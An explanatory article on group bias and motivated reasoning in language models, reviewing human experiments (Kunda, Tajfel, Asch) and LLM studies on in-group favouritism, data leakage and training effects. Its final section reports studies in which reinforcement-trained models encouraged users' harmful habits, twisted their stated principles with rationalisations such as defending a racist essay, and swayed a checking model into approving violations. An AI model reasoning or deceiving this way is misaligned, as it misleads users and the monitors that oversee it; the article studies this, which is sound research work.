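# Motivated Reasoning Induced by Social Context in Language Models

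## What are motivated reasoning and group bias?

Motivated reasoning means processing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one already favours. Psychologists use the idea to explain why people who look at the same facts often end up believing what they wanted to believe. Group bias is a looser term for the ways people treat members of their own group, and those members' claims, differently from outsiders and their claims. The two overlap when belonging to a group gives someone a reason to prefer one conclusion, as when a party's supporters weigh the case for a policy the party has proposed.

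Researchers have recently begun to look for motivated reasoning and group bias in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model's judgments sometimes change when a user or programmer tells it that it belongs to a group, or shows it answers from other models that carry group labels. Whether this is motivated reasoning is an open question, and most researchers studying it borrow their designs and terms from a handful of experiments on people. The in-group is the group a person belongs to, or the group a prompt assigns a model to. An out-group is a group the person or model does not belong to.

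### Accuracy goals and directional goals

Most later work rests on a distinction that Kunda (1990) set out in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review of the psychological evidence. People with an accuracy goal want the correct conclusion, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular conclusion. Kunda argued that people with an accuracy goal use the beliefs and ways of reasoning they consider most appropriate, while those with a directional goal use the ones most likely to produce the conclusion they want.

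Her everyday example is someone who wants to believe she will succeed academically. She searches her memory and recalls more successes than failures. She may also form a theory about why her character suits her to study. Each step seems reasonable to her, and she does not notice that she also knows things that would support the opposite prediction.

Kunda argues that people cannot believe whatever they want, because they try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer and accept the unwelcome conclusion if they fail. A directional goal should therefore matter most where the evidence leaves room for argument. The process feels fair to people because they are weighing reasons, and Kunda, following earlier authors, called this an "illusion of objectivity".

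Experimenters create accuracy goals by making mistakes more consequential without making any one answer more attractive, for instance by telling participants that they will have to justify their judgments to others. In the studies that Kunda reviewed, participants given such instructions relied less on first impressions, and less on ethnic stereotypes when they marked essays. The instruction helped when participants received it before they saw the evidence but had no effect afterwards, so it seems to change how people take evidence in. It can also make reasoning worse. In one study, participants who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant information than other participants did.

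A group can easily give its members a directional goal. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, a preprint by Pate, He and colleagues (2026), gives the example of people who endorse their party's proposal because they want to agree with its leaders, regardless of the arguments. It also describes a 2014 experiment in which Bolsen and colleagues asked people for their views on an American energy law. Compared with a control group, participants who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position, while those who expected to have to justify their opinion of the law did not. Psychologists still dispute whether such experiments reveal motives or only differences in what people already believed.

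Self-categorization theory, which Spears (2021) reviews in *Social Influence and Group Identity*, gives a deeper reason to expect the effect, at least in humans. It holds that people who identify strongly with a group treat it as part of who they are. If so, a finding that embarrasses the group is unwelcome to them even when nobody is watching and they have nothing to gain.

### Three experiments on groups

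Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, wanted to know how little it takes for people to favour their own side. He published a series of experiments on this in 1970 and, with colleagues, in 1971. In the first, 64 schoolboys estimated the number of dots on a screen. The experimenters told the boys they were being grouped by their estimates, but assigned them at random. Each boy then divided points worth small sums of money between pairs of other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups. He could not give any points to himself. Most boys gave more to members of their own group.

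A further experiment, with groups supposedly based on taste in paintings, made boys choose between getting more points for their own group and having it beat the other group. On one scale of options, a boy could give a member of his own group as many as 19 points, but a member of the other group would then get 25. At the low end, the two would get 7 and 1. The boys' choices clearly leaned towards the low end, where their own group got less but came out ahead. Psychologists call these minimal groups because they are defined only by an arbitrary label and have no history, shared interests or reputation. Later work by Billig and Tajfel, which Spears cites, suggests that categorising people drives the favouritism, rather than any similarity between them.

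Solomon Asch's experiments, two decades earlier, concerned answers instead of money. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956), 123 male students each sat with seven to nine others who were secretly working for Asch. Everybody had to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. On 12 of the 18 comparisons, Asch's helpers all gave the same wrong answer. The real participants erred on 36.8% of these 12, although the task was easy enough that 37 students who judged alone erred on only 0.7% of them. About a quarter of the real participants never went along with the group, while a slightly larger share did so on eight or more of the 12.

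The figure more often quoted for Asch is about 32%, from an earlier report of 1951. The rate fell to about 5.5% when a single ally gave the correct answer, according to Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, a preprint that applies Asch's design to language models. Psychologists call the behaviour conformity, meaning that a person drops their own answer for the one their peers give. The name can be a misleading summary of Asch's results, since his participants dissented about twice as often as they conformed (Jetten and Hornsey, 2014, *The line between conformity and resistance*).

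Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990), in *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are*, added a group label to Asch's majority. According to a teaching summary of the experiment, *Abrams et al (1990)*, they recruited fifty psychology undergraduates and introduced the three helpers as either fellow psychology students or students of ancient history. Some participants answered aloud, while others wrote their answers privately, on the pretext that the experimenter needed someone to keep the record. The helpers all gave the same wrong answer on nine trials, and the table shows how many of these the average participant copied.

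| Who formed the majority | Participant answered aloud | Participant answered in private |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology students (in-group) | 5.23 | 3.00 |
| Ancient history students (out-group) | 0.75 | 2.33 |

When participants answered aloud, they followed their in-group's wrong answers about 58% of the time and an out-group's wrong answers about 8% of the time. The difference was small and not statistically significant when they answered in private.

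Soffer and colleagues, among others, report that conformity rose to 58% and fell to 8% from an "identity-neutral baseline" of 32%. In the summary of the experiment, however, 32% is the overall rate across all four conditions (138 conforming answers out of a possible 432), and every participant faced a majority with a group label. The figure is easy to mistake for a baseline because it is close to Asch's own result, which came from a different experiment on different students. The experiment shows a gap of fifty percentage points between in-group and out-group when answers were public. Without a condition that leaves the groups out, it cannot show how much of that gap came from extra trust in psychologists and how much from a wish to differ from historians.

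### Why people follow a majority

People repeat what others have said for two different reasons, which Deutsch and Gerard named in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Psychologists still use their terms. Under informational influence, people accept what others say as evidence about reality. Under normative influence, they try to meet others' expectations in order to fit in. Asch's participants gave both kinds of explanation afterwards. Jetten and Hornsey recount that some had not wanted to look foolish, and others had decided that so many people could hardly be wrong.

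Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two by changing the social stakes without changing the lines. In one version of Asch's task, participants sat behind partitions, pressed buttons to answer, and saw lights that supposedly showed the others' answers. Some were also told that they were competing as a group, and that the five groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. The average participant made 5.92 errors in the majority's direction without the competition and 12.47 with it, even though each error hurt the group's chances of winning. Nearly half of the participants in the competing groups spontaneously mentioned a sense of obligation to the others, and nobody outside those groups did.

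The public and private columns in the table above also fit normative influence, since the in-group has less influence when nobody can hear the answer. Bond's *Group Size and Conformity*, which analysed 125 experiments of Asch's type, similarly argues that normative influence is likely to be stronger when people answer in public, face to face with the majority.

The division is not entirely clean. Self-categorization theorists, whose case Spears sets out, hold that people also trust their in-group as a source of information, because they expect its members to see the world as they do. Following one's own group can then be sincere, and even sensible if the group knows more. Someone who changes their answer because they trust a reliable majority is pursuing an accuracy goal, which is very different from motivated reasoning.

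### How language models work

A large language model is a program that continues text. It calculates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The result depends on the model's weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, adjusted during training. The model's architecture is the fixed plan for combining those numbers with the text. Most current models use variants of one architecture, the transformer, so papers that compare "architectures" often compare model families, such as Llama and Qwen, which come from different developers and differ in training data at least as much as in design.

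Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights until it predicts a very large collection of human writing well. The resulting pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of good answers, and reward the answers that human raters or other models prefer, until it behaves as an assistant. Many researchers call a pretrained model a "base model", but Pate and colleagues use "base LLM" to mean an ordinary assistant model that has not been given a persona (an identity or role to adopt).

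A model's weights don't change in ordinary use. Its responses vary between conversations because of the prompt, which is the text the model receives, and some randomness in how the software picks words. Because of this randomness, experimenters usually ask a model the same question many times. The prompt often includes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer or programmer and comes before the user's question. An experimenter can assign a model to a group with one sentence in the system prompt. In one condition of their experiment, Soffer and colleagues used the system prompt to tell each model that it was in Group Blue and that the other participants belonged to Blue or Green.

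The peers do not have to be real. In that experiment, the researchers put seven wrong answers in the prompt, each labelled, as the answers of "other participants". In other studies, several models do exchange messages, but this works in a similar way, with a program copying what one model has written into the prompts of the others. Experimenters can also ask a model for a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the answer. This often improves answers to hard questions, but it may not show why the model gave the answer it did.

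### What "motivated" means for a model

Kunda defined motivation as any wish, desire or preference about the outcome of reasoning, and deliberately left aside how the mind represents such motives. A language model's reasoning is motivated in a functional sense if the model systematically favours one conclusion when handling evidence, and if this bias shifts when the favoured conclusion changes. This definition does not assume that the model has wishes or feelings, such as loyalty to Group Blue or a dislike of losing arguments.

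Even in this thin sense, the term doesn't cover everything people often use it for. A model in Group Blue might award more points to other Blue participants than to Green ones, as Tajfel's schoolboys did for their own groups. This is favouritism in sharing out goods, and it involves no claim that could be true or false. The model might instead repeat a wrong answer because seven Blue participants gave it. This is conformity, which can happen without any reasoning about the question, in a model as in a person who calls out the wrong line while seeing which one is right.

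In selective reasoning, group membership changes how the model weighs evidence, which is what Kunda's account describes. For example, a model assigned to Blue might read a study that counts against Blue's position and mark its methods as weak, then mark the same methods as sound after being reassigned to Green. An experimenter can detect this only by holding the evidence constant and measuring how the model treats it, because the final answer would look the same if the model had simply copied its group.

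People who want to reach a particular conclusion (a "directional goal") produce justifications that seem objective even to themselves, so a fair-sounding chain of thought from a model does not rule out bias towards the group's conclusion.

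## Can an effect of context be independent of training?

Suppose a model accepts a claim more often when it comes from the model's own group than when it comes from another group. This effect depends on the model's training data and architecture, even though the model is the same in both cases. Experiments can test weaker forms of independence, and a result can support one of them without supporting the others.

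### Why training always plays a part

Before training, a language model's weights are typically random numbers, as seantrott explains in *How a model got its weights*. An untrained model has its architecture, but if given the prompt "You are in Group Blue", it would produce a meaningless string of word fragments. The architecture plays a part in every response, but the word "group" has a sensible effect on the output only because training has adjusted the weights.

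In the preprint *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) traced how a group cue affects processing inside two versions of GPT-2 and two of Llama. All four models continue sentences more positively after "we" than after "they". The researchers estimated how much each internal connection contributed to this bias, then replaced the signals on the top 1% of connections with signals from a prompt that had a meaningless placeholder instead of the group's name. This cut the measured bias by 35.6% in Llama-3, compared with 9.9% for randomly chosen connections. In the smallest model, the figures were only 3.2% and 1.6%. The replacement also damaged the models' general language ability, so these connections have other functions too.

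Prama and colleagues then trained the models further on the complete works of Shakespeare, which have no overlap in topic with the test prompts. Of the 300 connections that had mattered most for "we" sentences, only 2% were still among the top 300 in Llama-2, compared with 92% in the smallest GPT-2. Further training, even on unrelated text, can therefore change which connections a model uses to get from "we" to a positive sentence.

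### Three claims that experiments can test

The most modest claim is that the same weights give different answers when only the group cue changes. Soffer and colleagues tested this by changing the group label on a majority that gave wrong answers. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) describes a similar test, in which a model sees identical wrong content from either an in-group or an out-group agent. If the answers differ by more than chance, the label caused the difference, because the model's training is the same in both conditions. Training may still be why the model responds to labels at all.

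Another claim is that the effect appears even with groups that have no history in the training data. Using an invented group prevents a model from drawing on what it has learned about a real one, as it could if it were assigned to the Democratic Party. Even the word "Blue" has associations, including with Democrats, so experimenters need to vary which group gets which name. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) reshuffled arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold for every simulated society, so that no name had a consistent meaning. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that models can even form new biases about artificial groups that do not differ. Such designs rule out stereotypes about a particular group as the cause, but not general ideas about how groups behave.

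The broadest claim is that the effect recurs in models with different training data or architectures. No experiment on a single model can support this claim.

### Notation and an invented example

Let Y(T, C) be the rate at which a model with training T accepts a claim in context C. The claim and the evidence for it are the same in every context. In the in-group context, the claim comes from the model's own group; in the out-group context, it comes from the other group; and in the neutral context, the prompt mentions no groups. When researchers compare model families, T must also include the architecture.

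- Inherited difference = Y(T1, neutral) − Y(T2, neutral)
- Induced effect = Y(T, in-group) − Y(T, out-group)
- Interaction = the induced effect in one model − the induced effect in the other

The inherited difference compares two models without a group cue, while the induced effect compares the same model across contexts. The interaction measures whether the two models differ in susceptibility, meaning how strongly the group cue affects them. All the numbers in this table are invented.

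| Model | Out-group | Neutral | In-group | Induced effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20% | 30% | 40% | 20 points |
| Q | 50% | 60% | 70% | 20 points |
| Q, alternative version | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

Q accepts the claim more readily than P, with an inherited difference of 30 points. The label has the same 20-point effect on both, so the interaction is zero. A researcher who tested only P with an out-group claim and Q with an in-group claim would find a gap of 50 points and could not tell how much of it came from the label. The neutral column shows that P's 20 points consist of 10 points of extra trust in its own group and 10 points of extra distrust of the other.

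Now suppose that Q accepts the claim 60% of the time whatever the label. The inherited difference is still 30 points, and the label still causes an induced effect of 20 points in P. But Q's induced effect is zero, so the interaction is 20 points. The average induced effect is 10 points, which matches neither model. Something in Q's training or architecture prevents the label from having any effect, so it would be wrong to claim that the effect holds for models in general.

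Real models can differ this much. In one of Chen's tasks, an agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and could keep none. Chen measured how much seeing the group labels increased the in-group member's lead. The increase was 9.57 points for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.00 for GPT-6 Astra, both OpenAI models. The task measures favouritism in dividing points, not belief, but the difference between the two models is close to the largest it could produce.

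The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. In the first version of the example, the switch from out-group to in-group multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 2.7 in P and 2.3 in Q, so a researcher who works with odds would find a small interaction where one who works with percentages would find none. Models near the top of a scale may also look less susceptible than they are. If a model already accepts 95% of neutral claims, for example, its own group's label cannot add 10 points.

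*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used a measure of nearly the same form. It scored 32 biases, including in-group bias, mostly as the difference between a model's answers to a prompt with a biasing element and its answers to a neutral prompt. Models built on the same pretrained model had more similar scores than models that shared only their finetuning data. This suggests that training affects how much a biasing element changes a model's answers, as well as how the model answers without it.

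### The objection that the rule itself comes from human text

The strongest objection is that models learn a general rule from human writing, "side with your own group". People in novels, match reports and political arguments follow this rule across many different groups. A model that had learned it could apply it to Group Blue without having read about a Group Blue. Inventing new labels does not answer this objection, because experimenters must still tell the model in the prompt that the label marks a group it belongs to.

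In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found favouritism among 64 simulated agents with arbitrary groups, and they attribute it to regularities that the models absorbed from human social data. This is an interpretation, since that experiment varied group membership but not the models' training data. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) gives it some support, concluding that models can pick up the group biases in their training text.

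A related worry is that the experiment itself may be in the model's training data, a problem researchers call data leakage. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raised this concern about an experiment in which pairs of models repeatedly chose between arbitrary options. Both models gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each model could see only its own past games, yet whole populations settled on one option, which the experimenters described as the spontaneous emergence of a convention.

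Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the rules of the game and asked each one ten times whether the set-up resembled anything in social science. Most models recognised a coordination game and knew that the best move after a match was to repeat it. Fewer could predict how the game would end. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the models may only be reproducing published findings, and that an outside observer could not distinguish this from real self-organisation. They call the problem "intractable" unless researchers strictly control the training data.

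Experiments on groups are at least as likely to appear in training data, since any account of social psychology is likely to describe Tajfel's schoolboys and Asch's lines. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulation studies, reports that six recent models identified what a study was testing in 65.2% of cases. Conformity studies were especially easy to recognise, and most of the models failed to identify the aim in only 15.6% of them. An earlier trial with older models averaged 50.8%, which the paper presents as a sign that the problem grows as models improve. But that trial covered only 39 papers, so a different mix of studies could explain part of the rise.

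The original experimenters, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), argue in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the options in their game were interchangeable, so knowing the game would not tell a model which option everyone would settle on. When they asked models whether they were playing against one opponent or a population, the models always answered one opponent. The experimenters had also found that a small, stubborn minority could overturn an established convention, which should not happen if models were following a script. They add that a model can recognise a game without using that knowledge, but admit that this is difficult to test conclusively.

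Their first argument does not apply well to groups. Tajfel's result is famous and has a definite direction, so a model that recognised the set-up could predict the expected result. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that this is a problem for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can refuse. In their informal trials, most models said they had based their choices on the existing literature.

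A better reply is that, although models learned the rule from people, the rule and what triggers it are separate causes that researchers can vary separately. Drivers stop at a red light because they have learned to, but the light still causes a particular car to stop. Someone could test the light's effect by changing it while keeping the same drivers, or test the effect of learning by bringing in drivers who had learned a different rule.

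The simplest version of this in the notation is

Y(T, C) = b(T) + s(T) × x(C)

where b is the model's acceptance rate with no groups, s is its susceptibility, and x is −½ for an out-group claim, 0 for a neutral one and +½ for an in-group one. For P, b is 30 and s is 20, which gives the 20, 30 and 40% in the table. The induced effect is s(T), and it disappears if either the susceptibility or the difference between the labels is zero. There is no answer to the question of what share of P's 20 points comes from training and what share from the label, just as there is no answer to how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

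Chen varied the trigger, which bears directly on leakage. Each model read an invented record of ten rounds of point-sharing. When the record showed each group favouring itself, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own group's member 8.96 points more than the other group's member. When the record showed its own group favouring the other group, it gave its own group's member 9.01 points less. All 15 OpenAI models in the experiment reversed in this way, though the smallest only slightly. GPT-6 Astra, which had not responded to labels alone, also favoured whichever group the record favoured, so a model may respond to one kind of social context but not another.

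Chen presents this experiment as an answer to the leakage objection. It shows that the context decided which group gained, and it counts against the idea that the models were repeating Tajfel's result or following a fixed rule of siding with their own group. It cannot show that the models' behavior is independent of human text, because they could also have learned the rule "do as your group does" from people's writing.

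### Why recurrence across model families proves little

If several model families favour their own group, the effect probably does not come from a quirk of one company's data. It may still come from data that all the companies used. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, so Llama and Qwen models will have learned from many of the same pages.

Different model families can make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes, and found that each pair's errors had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82. It lists overlapping training data, similar post-training and the shared transformer architecture as possible reasons. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong on one test set, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of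 the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they shared neither.

This affects how much weight a long list of models deserves. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models for rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models. Under the standard formula N/(1 + (N − 1)r), where N is the number of answers and r their correlation, 30 answers with this correlation are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. The correlation for responses to group labels could be higher or lower, but agreement among 30 models is unlikely to count as 30 independent confirmations.

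Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion from recurrence, that training data is the cause. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found the same distortions in what four model families produced about the world's writing systems. It argues that because the companies and training methods differed, the distortions must come from the web text that all four had in common. This also goes too far, because similar post-training could make models alike. Still, the same pattern of results fits both a cause outside the training data and a cause in the data that everyone uses.

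The experiment itself can also make models agree. If a prompt strongly hints at the expected answer, models from every family may follow the hint, and running the prompt on more models would only repeat the mistake. The *PIMMUR Principles* audit judged that 50.6% of the prompts it examined imposed constraints that predetermined the outcome.

Researchers can learn more when an effect fails to recur. When Chen showed them bare labels, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 divided the points evenly, as GPT-6 Astra did. Their developers presumably trained them on large amounts of human writing too, so exposure to human writing is not enough to produce favouritism in that task. It is much harder to explain why these models behaved differently. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) shows that comparisons between models can mislead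 when developers have used knowledge of the test tasks in training. A model that divides points evenly may have been trained on similar tasks.

Prama and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty, since their four models differed in data, size and architecture at once. Experimenters can separate some causes by giving agents false labels. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) does this to distinguish the effect of the family name that agents see from the effect of the underlying model. To separate training data from architecture, experimenters would have to train one architecture from scratch on different collections of text, which Itzhak and colleagues call "costly and unrealistic".

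## How much group bias does training put into a model?

Because training models from scratch is expensive, most researchers who want to know where group bias comes from start with models that are already trained. They compare what the models write with what people write, or train the models a little further on selected text. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues did both in *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases*, a study of 77 models published in *Nature Computational Science* in December 2024.

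### Sentences about "we" and "they"

Hu and colleagues gave each model the words "We are" or "They are" and let it finish the sentence. One GPT-2 model continued "We are" with "a group of talented young people who are making it to the next level". The researchers discarded very short or repetitive sentences, usually 40 to 70% of the output, and kept 1,000 "We are" sentences and 1,000 "They are" sentences per model. A separate program then classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

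They summarised the results in two scores:

- In-group solidarity = odds that a "We are" sentence is positive ÷ odds that a "They are" sentence is positive
- Out-group hostility = odds that a "They are" sentence is negative ÷ odds that a "We are" sentence is negative

A score of 1 means the two kinds of sentence do not differ. The researchers estimated both scores with a regression that adjusts for sentence length and variety of vocabulary, which they used as rough measures of how well a model writes.

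They tested 56 of the 77 models with the bare two-word prompt. (An earlier preprint gave 56 as the total.) Across these models, solidarity was 1.93 and hostility was 2.15. Only four of the 56 showed no significant solidarity, and six showed no significant hostility. Larger models were no more positive about "we" than smaller ones in the same family, and very slightly more negative about "they".

Hu and colleagues report, as their first result, that "We are" sentences were 93% more likely to be positive. This is easy to misread because the 93% refers to odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of a model's "They are" sentences were positive, for example, a score of 1.93 would mean that about 45% of its "We are" sentences were positive, which is about 1.5 times the share, not 1.93 times.

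People write in a similar way. Hu and colleagues took sentences with the same openings from four large collections of web text commonly used for pretraining, and scored them as they had scored the models' sentences. Solidarity was 1.68 and hostility 1.70. Of the models, 44 did not differ significantly from the human average on solidarity, and 42 did not on hostility. In a commentary in the same journal, *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, Savcisens (2025) concluded that the models had "likely captured" these prejudices from their training data. That would explain the resemblance, but the evidence is only correlational.

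The two scores also measure less than their names suggest. Neither has a neutral baseline, such as sentences beginning "People are", so a high solidarity score could come from warmth about "we" or coolness about "they". The two openings may also be common in different kinds of writing. Much web text beginning "We are" comes from organisations describing themselves or addressing customers, and one model continued the phrase with an apology for "all the inconvenience this has caused to you". Hu and colleagues report that adjusting for the topic of the sentences made little difference, which counts against the simplest version of this worry. But a model that continues "We are" in a cheerful tone may only be predicting what someone who wrote those words would write next.

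### Does post-training reduce the bias?

Hu and colleagues found that post-trained models, the kind usually used in chatbots, generally had lower scores than pretrained models, mostly below 2. Several showed no significant solidarity or hostility. Most of the post-trained models could not handle the two-word prompt or gave much the same sentence every time, so the researchers instead gave them a random sentence from the web as context and asked for a new sentence beginning "We are" or "They are". The pretrained and post-trained models therefore differed in both training and prompt.

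The prompt itself affects the scores, and the direction varies by model. Of the few models that could respond to both versions, Jurassic-2 Jumbo Instruct showed less solidarity and hostility with the longer prompt, while Google's text-bison showed more of both.

Comparing models from the same family gives better evidence. Hu and colleagues compared pretrained models with versions trained to follow instructions, such as BLOOM with BLOOMZ. The instruction-tunedversions had significantly lower hostility, but not significantly lower solidarity. Models also trained on people's preferences between answers tended to score lower on both, although here the researchers again used the longer prompt for the tuned models.

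Sentiment may also be too narrow a measure of what post-training removes. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2026) found a similar gap between "we" and "they" in Mandarin. Instruction tuning often narrowed the gap in sentiment, but the gap in toxicity (rude or abusive language) was more persistent. Written Mandarin has a separate feminine form of "they", and in several models this form led to more toxic sentences than the default one. What the models have learned about women probably contributes to that difference, since a general bias against "them" would not explain it.

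### Changing the text a model learns from

To test whether text causes the bias, Hu and colleagues further trained every model in their GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on Twitter posts by American Republicans and Democrats. The models learned to predict the posts word by word, as in pretraining, in one pass through the data. The table gives the pooled scores as odds ratios.

| | Before the partisan posts | After the partisan posts |
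|---|---|---|
| In-group solidarity | 1.86 | 4.61 |
| Out-group hostility | 1.83 | 6.50 |

Hostility grew more than solidarity. Hu and colleagues describe the models as roughly five times more hostile after this training, though the hostility score rose by a factor of about 3.6. The models became less positive overall, but less so in "We are" sentences than in "They are" sentences.

Further training on almost any text might have changed the scores somewhat, so Hu and colleagues ran a more informative experiment in which they varied the posts. They trained separate copies of the smallest GPT-2 model on different versions of the collection. One version was complete, and the others lacked half or all of the positive sentences about "we", the negative sentences about "they", or both.

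Removing half of these sentences made little difference. Removing all the sentences of one kind reduced the bias further, and removing all of both kinds brought it to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below, with solidarity close to 1. Even training on partisan posts did not make the model more biased once these sentences were gone. The weak effect of removing half suggests that developers who filter their data would need to be thorough.

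This is good evidence that training text can cause the bias, since the copies started with the same weights and differed only in their training text. But the model is small, with 124 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as GPT-3. The outcome is also very close to the intervention, because a model trained on text without cheerful sentences about "we" will naturally write fewer of them. The experiment did not test whether the filtered model would also treat evidence from its own group differently.

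### Exchanging fine-tuning datasets

The Twitter experiment shows that added training text can create a bias, but it does not show which stage of ordinary training causes the biases in a finished chatbot. Post-training might introduce new biases or bring out ones the model already had from pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by swapping datasets between two models.

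Itzhak and colleagues used OLMo and T5, whose developers had fine-tuned them on different collections of instructions and answers, Tulu-2 for OLMo and Flan for T5. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each pretrained model on both collections, which produced four combinations. If a bias comes from the fine-tuning data, OLMo and T5 should resemble each other after training on the same collection. A bias that comes from the pretrained model should persist whichever collection is used.

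Chance also affects training, for instance through the order in which a model sees its examples. The researchers therefore trained each combination three times, each time with a different random seed, a number that fixes these chance elements. They then scored every model from −1 to 1 on each of 32 biases, with a positive score if the model shifted in the direction typical of people.

The researchers compared whole patterns of bias to see whether models were more alike when grouped by pretrained model or by fine-tuning data. One measure was the silhouette score, which has a maximum of 1 and is higher when groups are compact and far apart. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and by fine-tuning data 0.028, while random groups averaged 0.014. The researchers found the same ordering among six Llama 2 and Mistral models that other teams had fine-tuned.

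Pretraining therefore seems to matter more, but 0.104 is a low score on this scale. Models with different pretraining were on average only about 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so "pretraining" here covers everything fixed before fine-tuning, not only the training text.

Most of the 32 biases are general errors of judgment unrelated to group loyalty, such as loss aversion and anchoring (relying too heavily on the first number one sees). In-group bias is one of the few social ones, and its scores are very different from those for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The table shows the scores for both from all three training runs. The belief-bias scores come from the test for valid arguments.

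| Pretrained model | Fine-tuning data | Belief bias | In-group bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 (its own) | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 | 0.04, 0.35, 0.02 |
| OLMo | Flan | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 | 0.42, 0.11, 0.40 |
| T5 | Flan (its own) | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 | −0.04, −0.08, 0.67 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.36, 0.39, 0.71 |

The direction of belief bias depends on the pretrained model. The bias is negative in all six OLMo runs and positive in all six T5 runs, regardless of the fine-tuning data. This is a favourable case for finding such a pattern, since Itzhak and colleagues chose these two models partly because fine-tuning had pushed this bias in opposite directions.

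In-group bias shows no such pattern. Both models had higher average scores after learning from the other's data, and T5's score ranged from −0.08 to 0.67 when only the random seed changed. Three runs of each combination are too few to tell whether in-group bias comes from pretraining or fine-tuning. The conclusion that biases mainly originate in pretraining may hold for the 32 biases taken together but not for in-group bias.

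Even belief bias was hard to see before fine-tuning. The pretrained models scored 0.04 and −0.03 on it, while the versions their developers had fine-tuned scored −0.32 and 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues assume that pretraining leaves a hidden bias, which fine-tuning brings out. Alternatively, the pretrained models may have been barely able to do the task. They scored 28.6% and 23.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns about 25%, and a model that answers at random will have a bias score near zero.

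Differences in the tasks may also explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Hu and colleagues found more bias in pretrained models when they had models continue text, which is what pretraining teaches. Itzhak and colleagues asked models to make decisions and rate options, which pretrained models do badly. A bias can seem to appear or disappear during post-training because the model's ability to do the task has changed.

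### Motivated reasoning without any groups

These studies measure tone and errors of judgment, and a model can show either without building a case for a conclusion it favours. Reinforcement learning can produce something closer to Kunda's motivated reasoning, even when no group is involved. In this training, a model produces several responses, a person or program scores them, and the model's weights change to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

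*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of "RL-induced motivated reasoning". The researchers trained a small Llama model to earn approval from simulated users, some of whom approved when it encouraged their harmful habits. They then asked the model to write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done in training. The reasoning consistently justified whatever the training had rewarded, usually by appealing to the user's well-being and sometimes by misreading the conversation. However, the researchers based this finding on reading selected examples.

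Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, a preprint, tried to measure it. They trained copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct in five settings, each with fewer than 240 training examples:

- One copy earned a higher score the more fully it complied with harmful requests.
- Two copies gave advice on choosing between a safe option and a gamble. One earned a point for recommending the safe option, and the other for recommending the gamble.
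- Two copies gave advice on choosing between a small reward now and a larger one later, again with opposite scoring.

Every copy wrote out its reasoning before its answer. In each of ten rounds, the researchers generated 16 responses per example and trained the model towards the best and away from the worst. They penalised badly formatted responses but did not reward any particular way of reasoning.

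They then tested the models on new examples, with a "constitution" (a list of principles to follow) in the system prompt. The principles always required the opposite of what training had rewarded. As training progressed, all the models followed their constitutions less, and their reasoning increasingly twisted the principles to fit the answer. In one case, the constitution called for the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate reward and argued that the later one might not be needed in a year. In another, the model defended writing a racist essay, arguing that it would make people angry and so lead to social change.

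Howe and Carroll had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate the reasoning from 1 (entirely genuine) to 5 (entirely motivated). The ratings rose over the ten rounds in all five settings. One of the researchers also rated 50 responses from one setting, and gave the same rating as Gemini on 27 and a rating within one point on 46. A smaller model that checked the answers caught violations when it saw only the answers, but approved more and more of those same violations after reading the reasoning.

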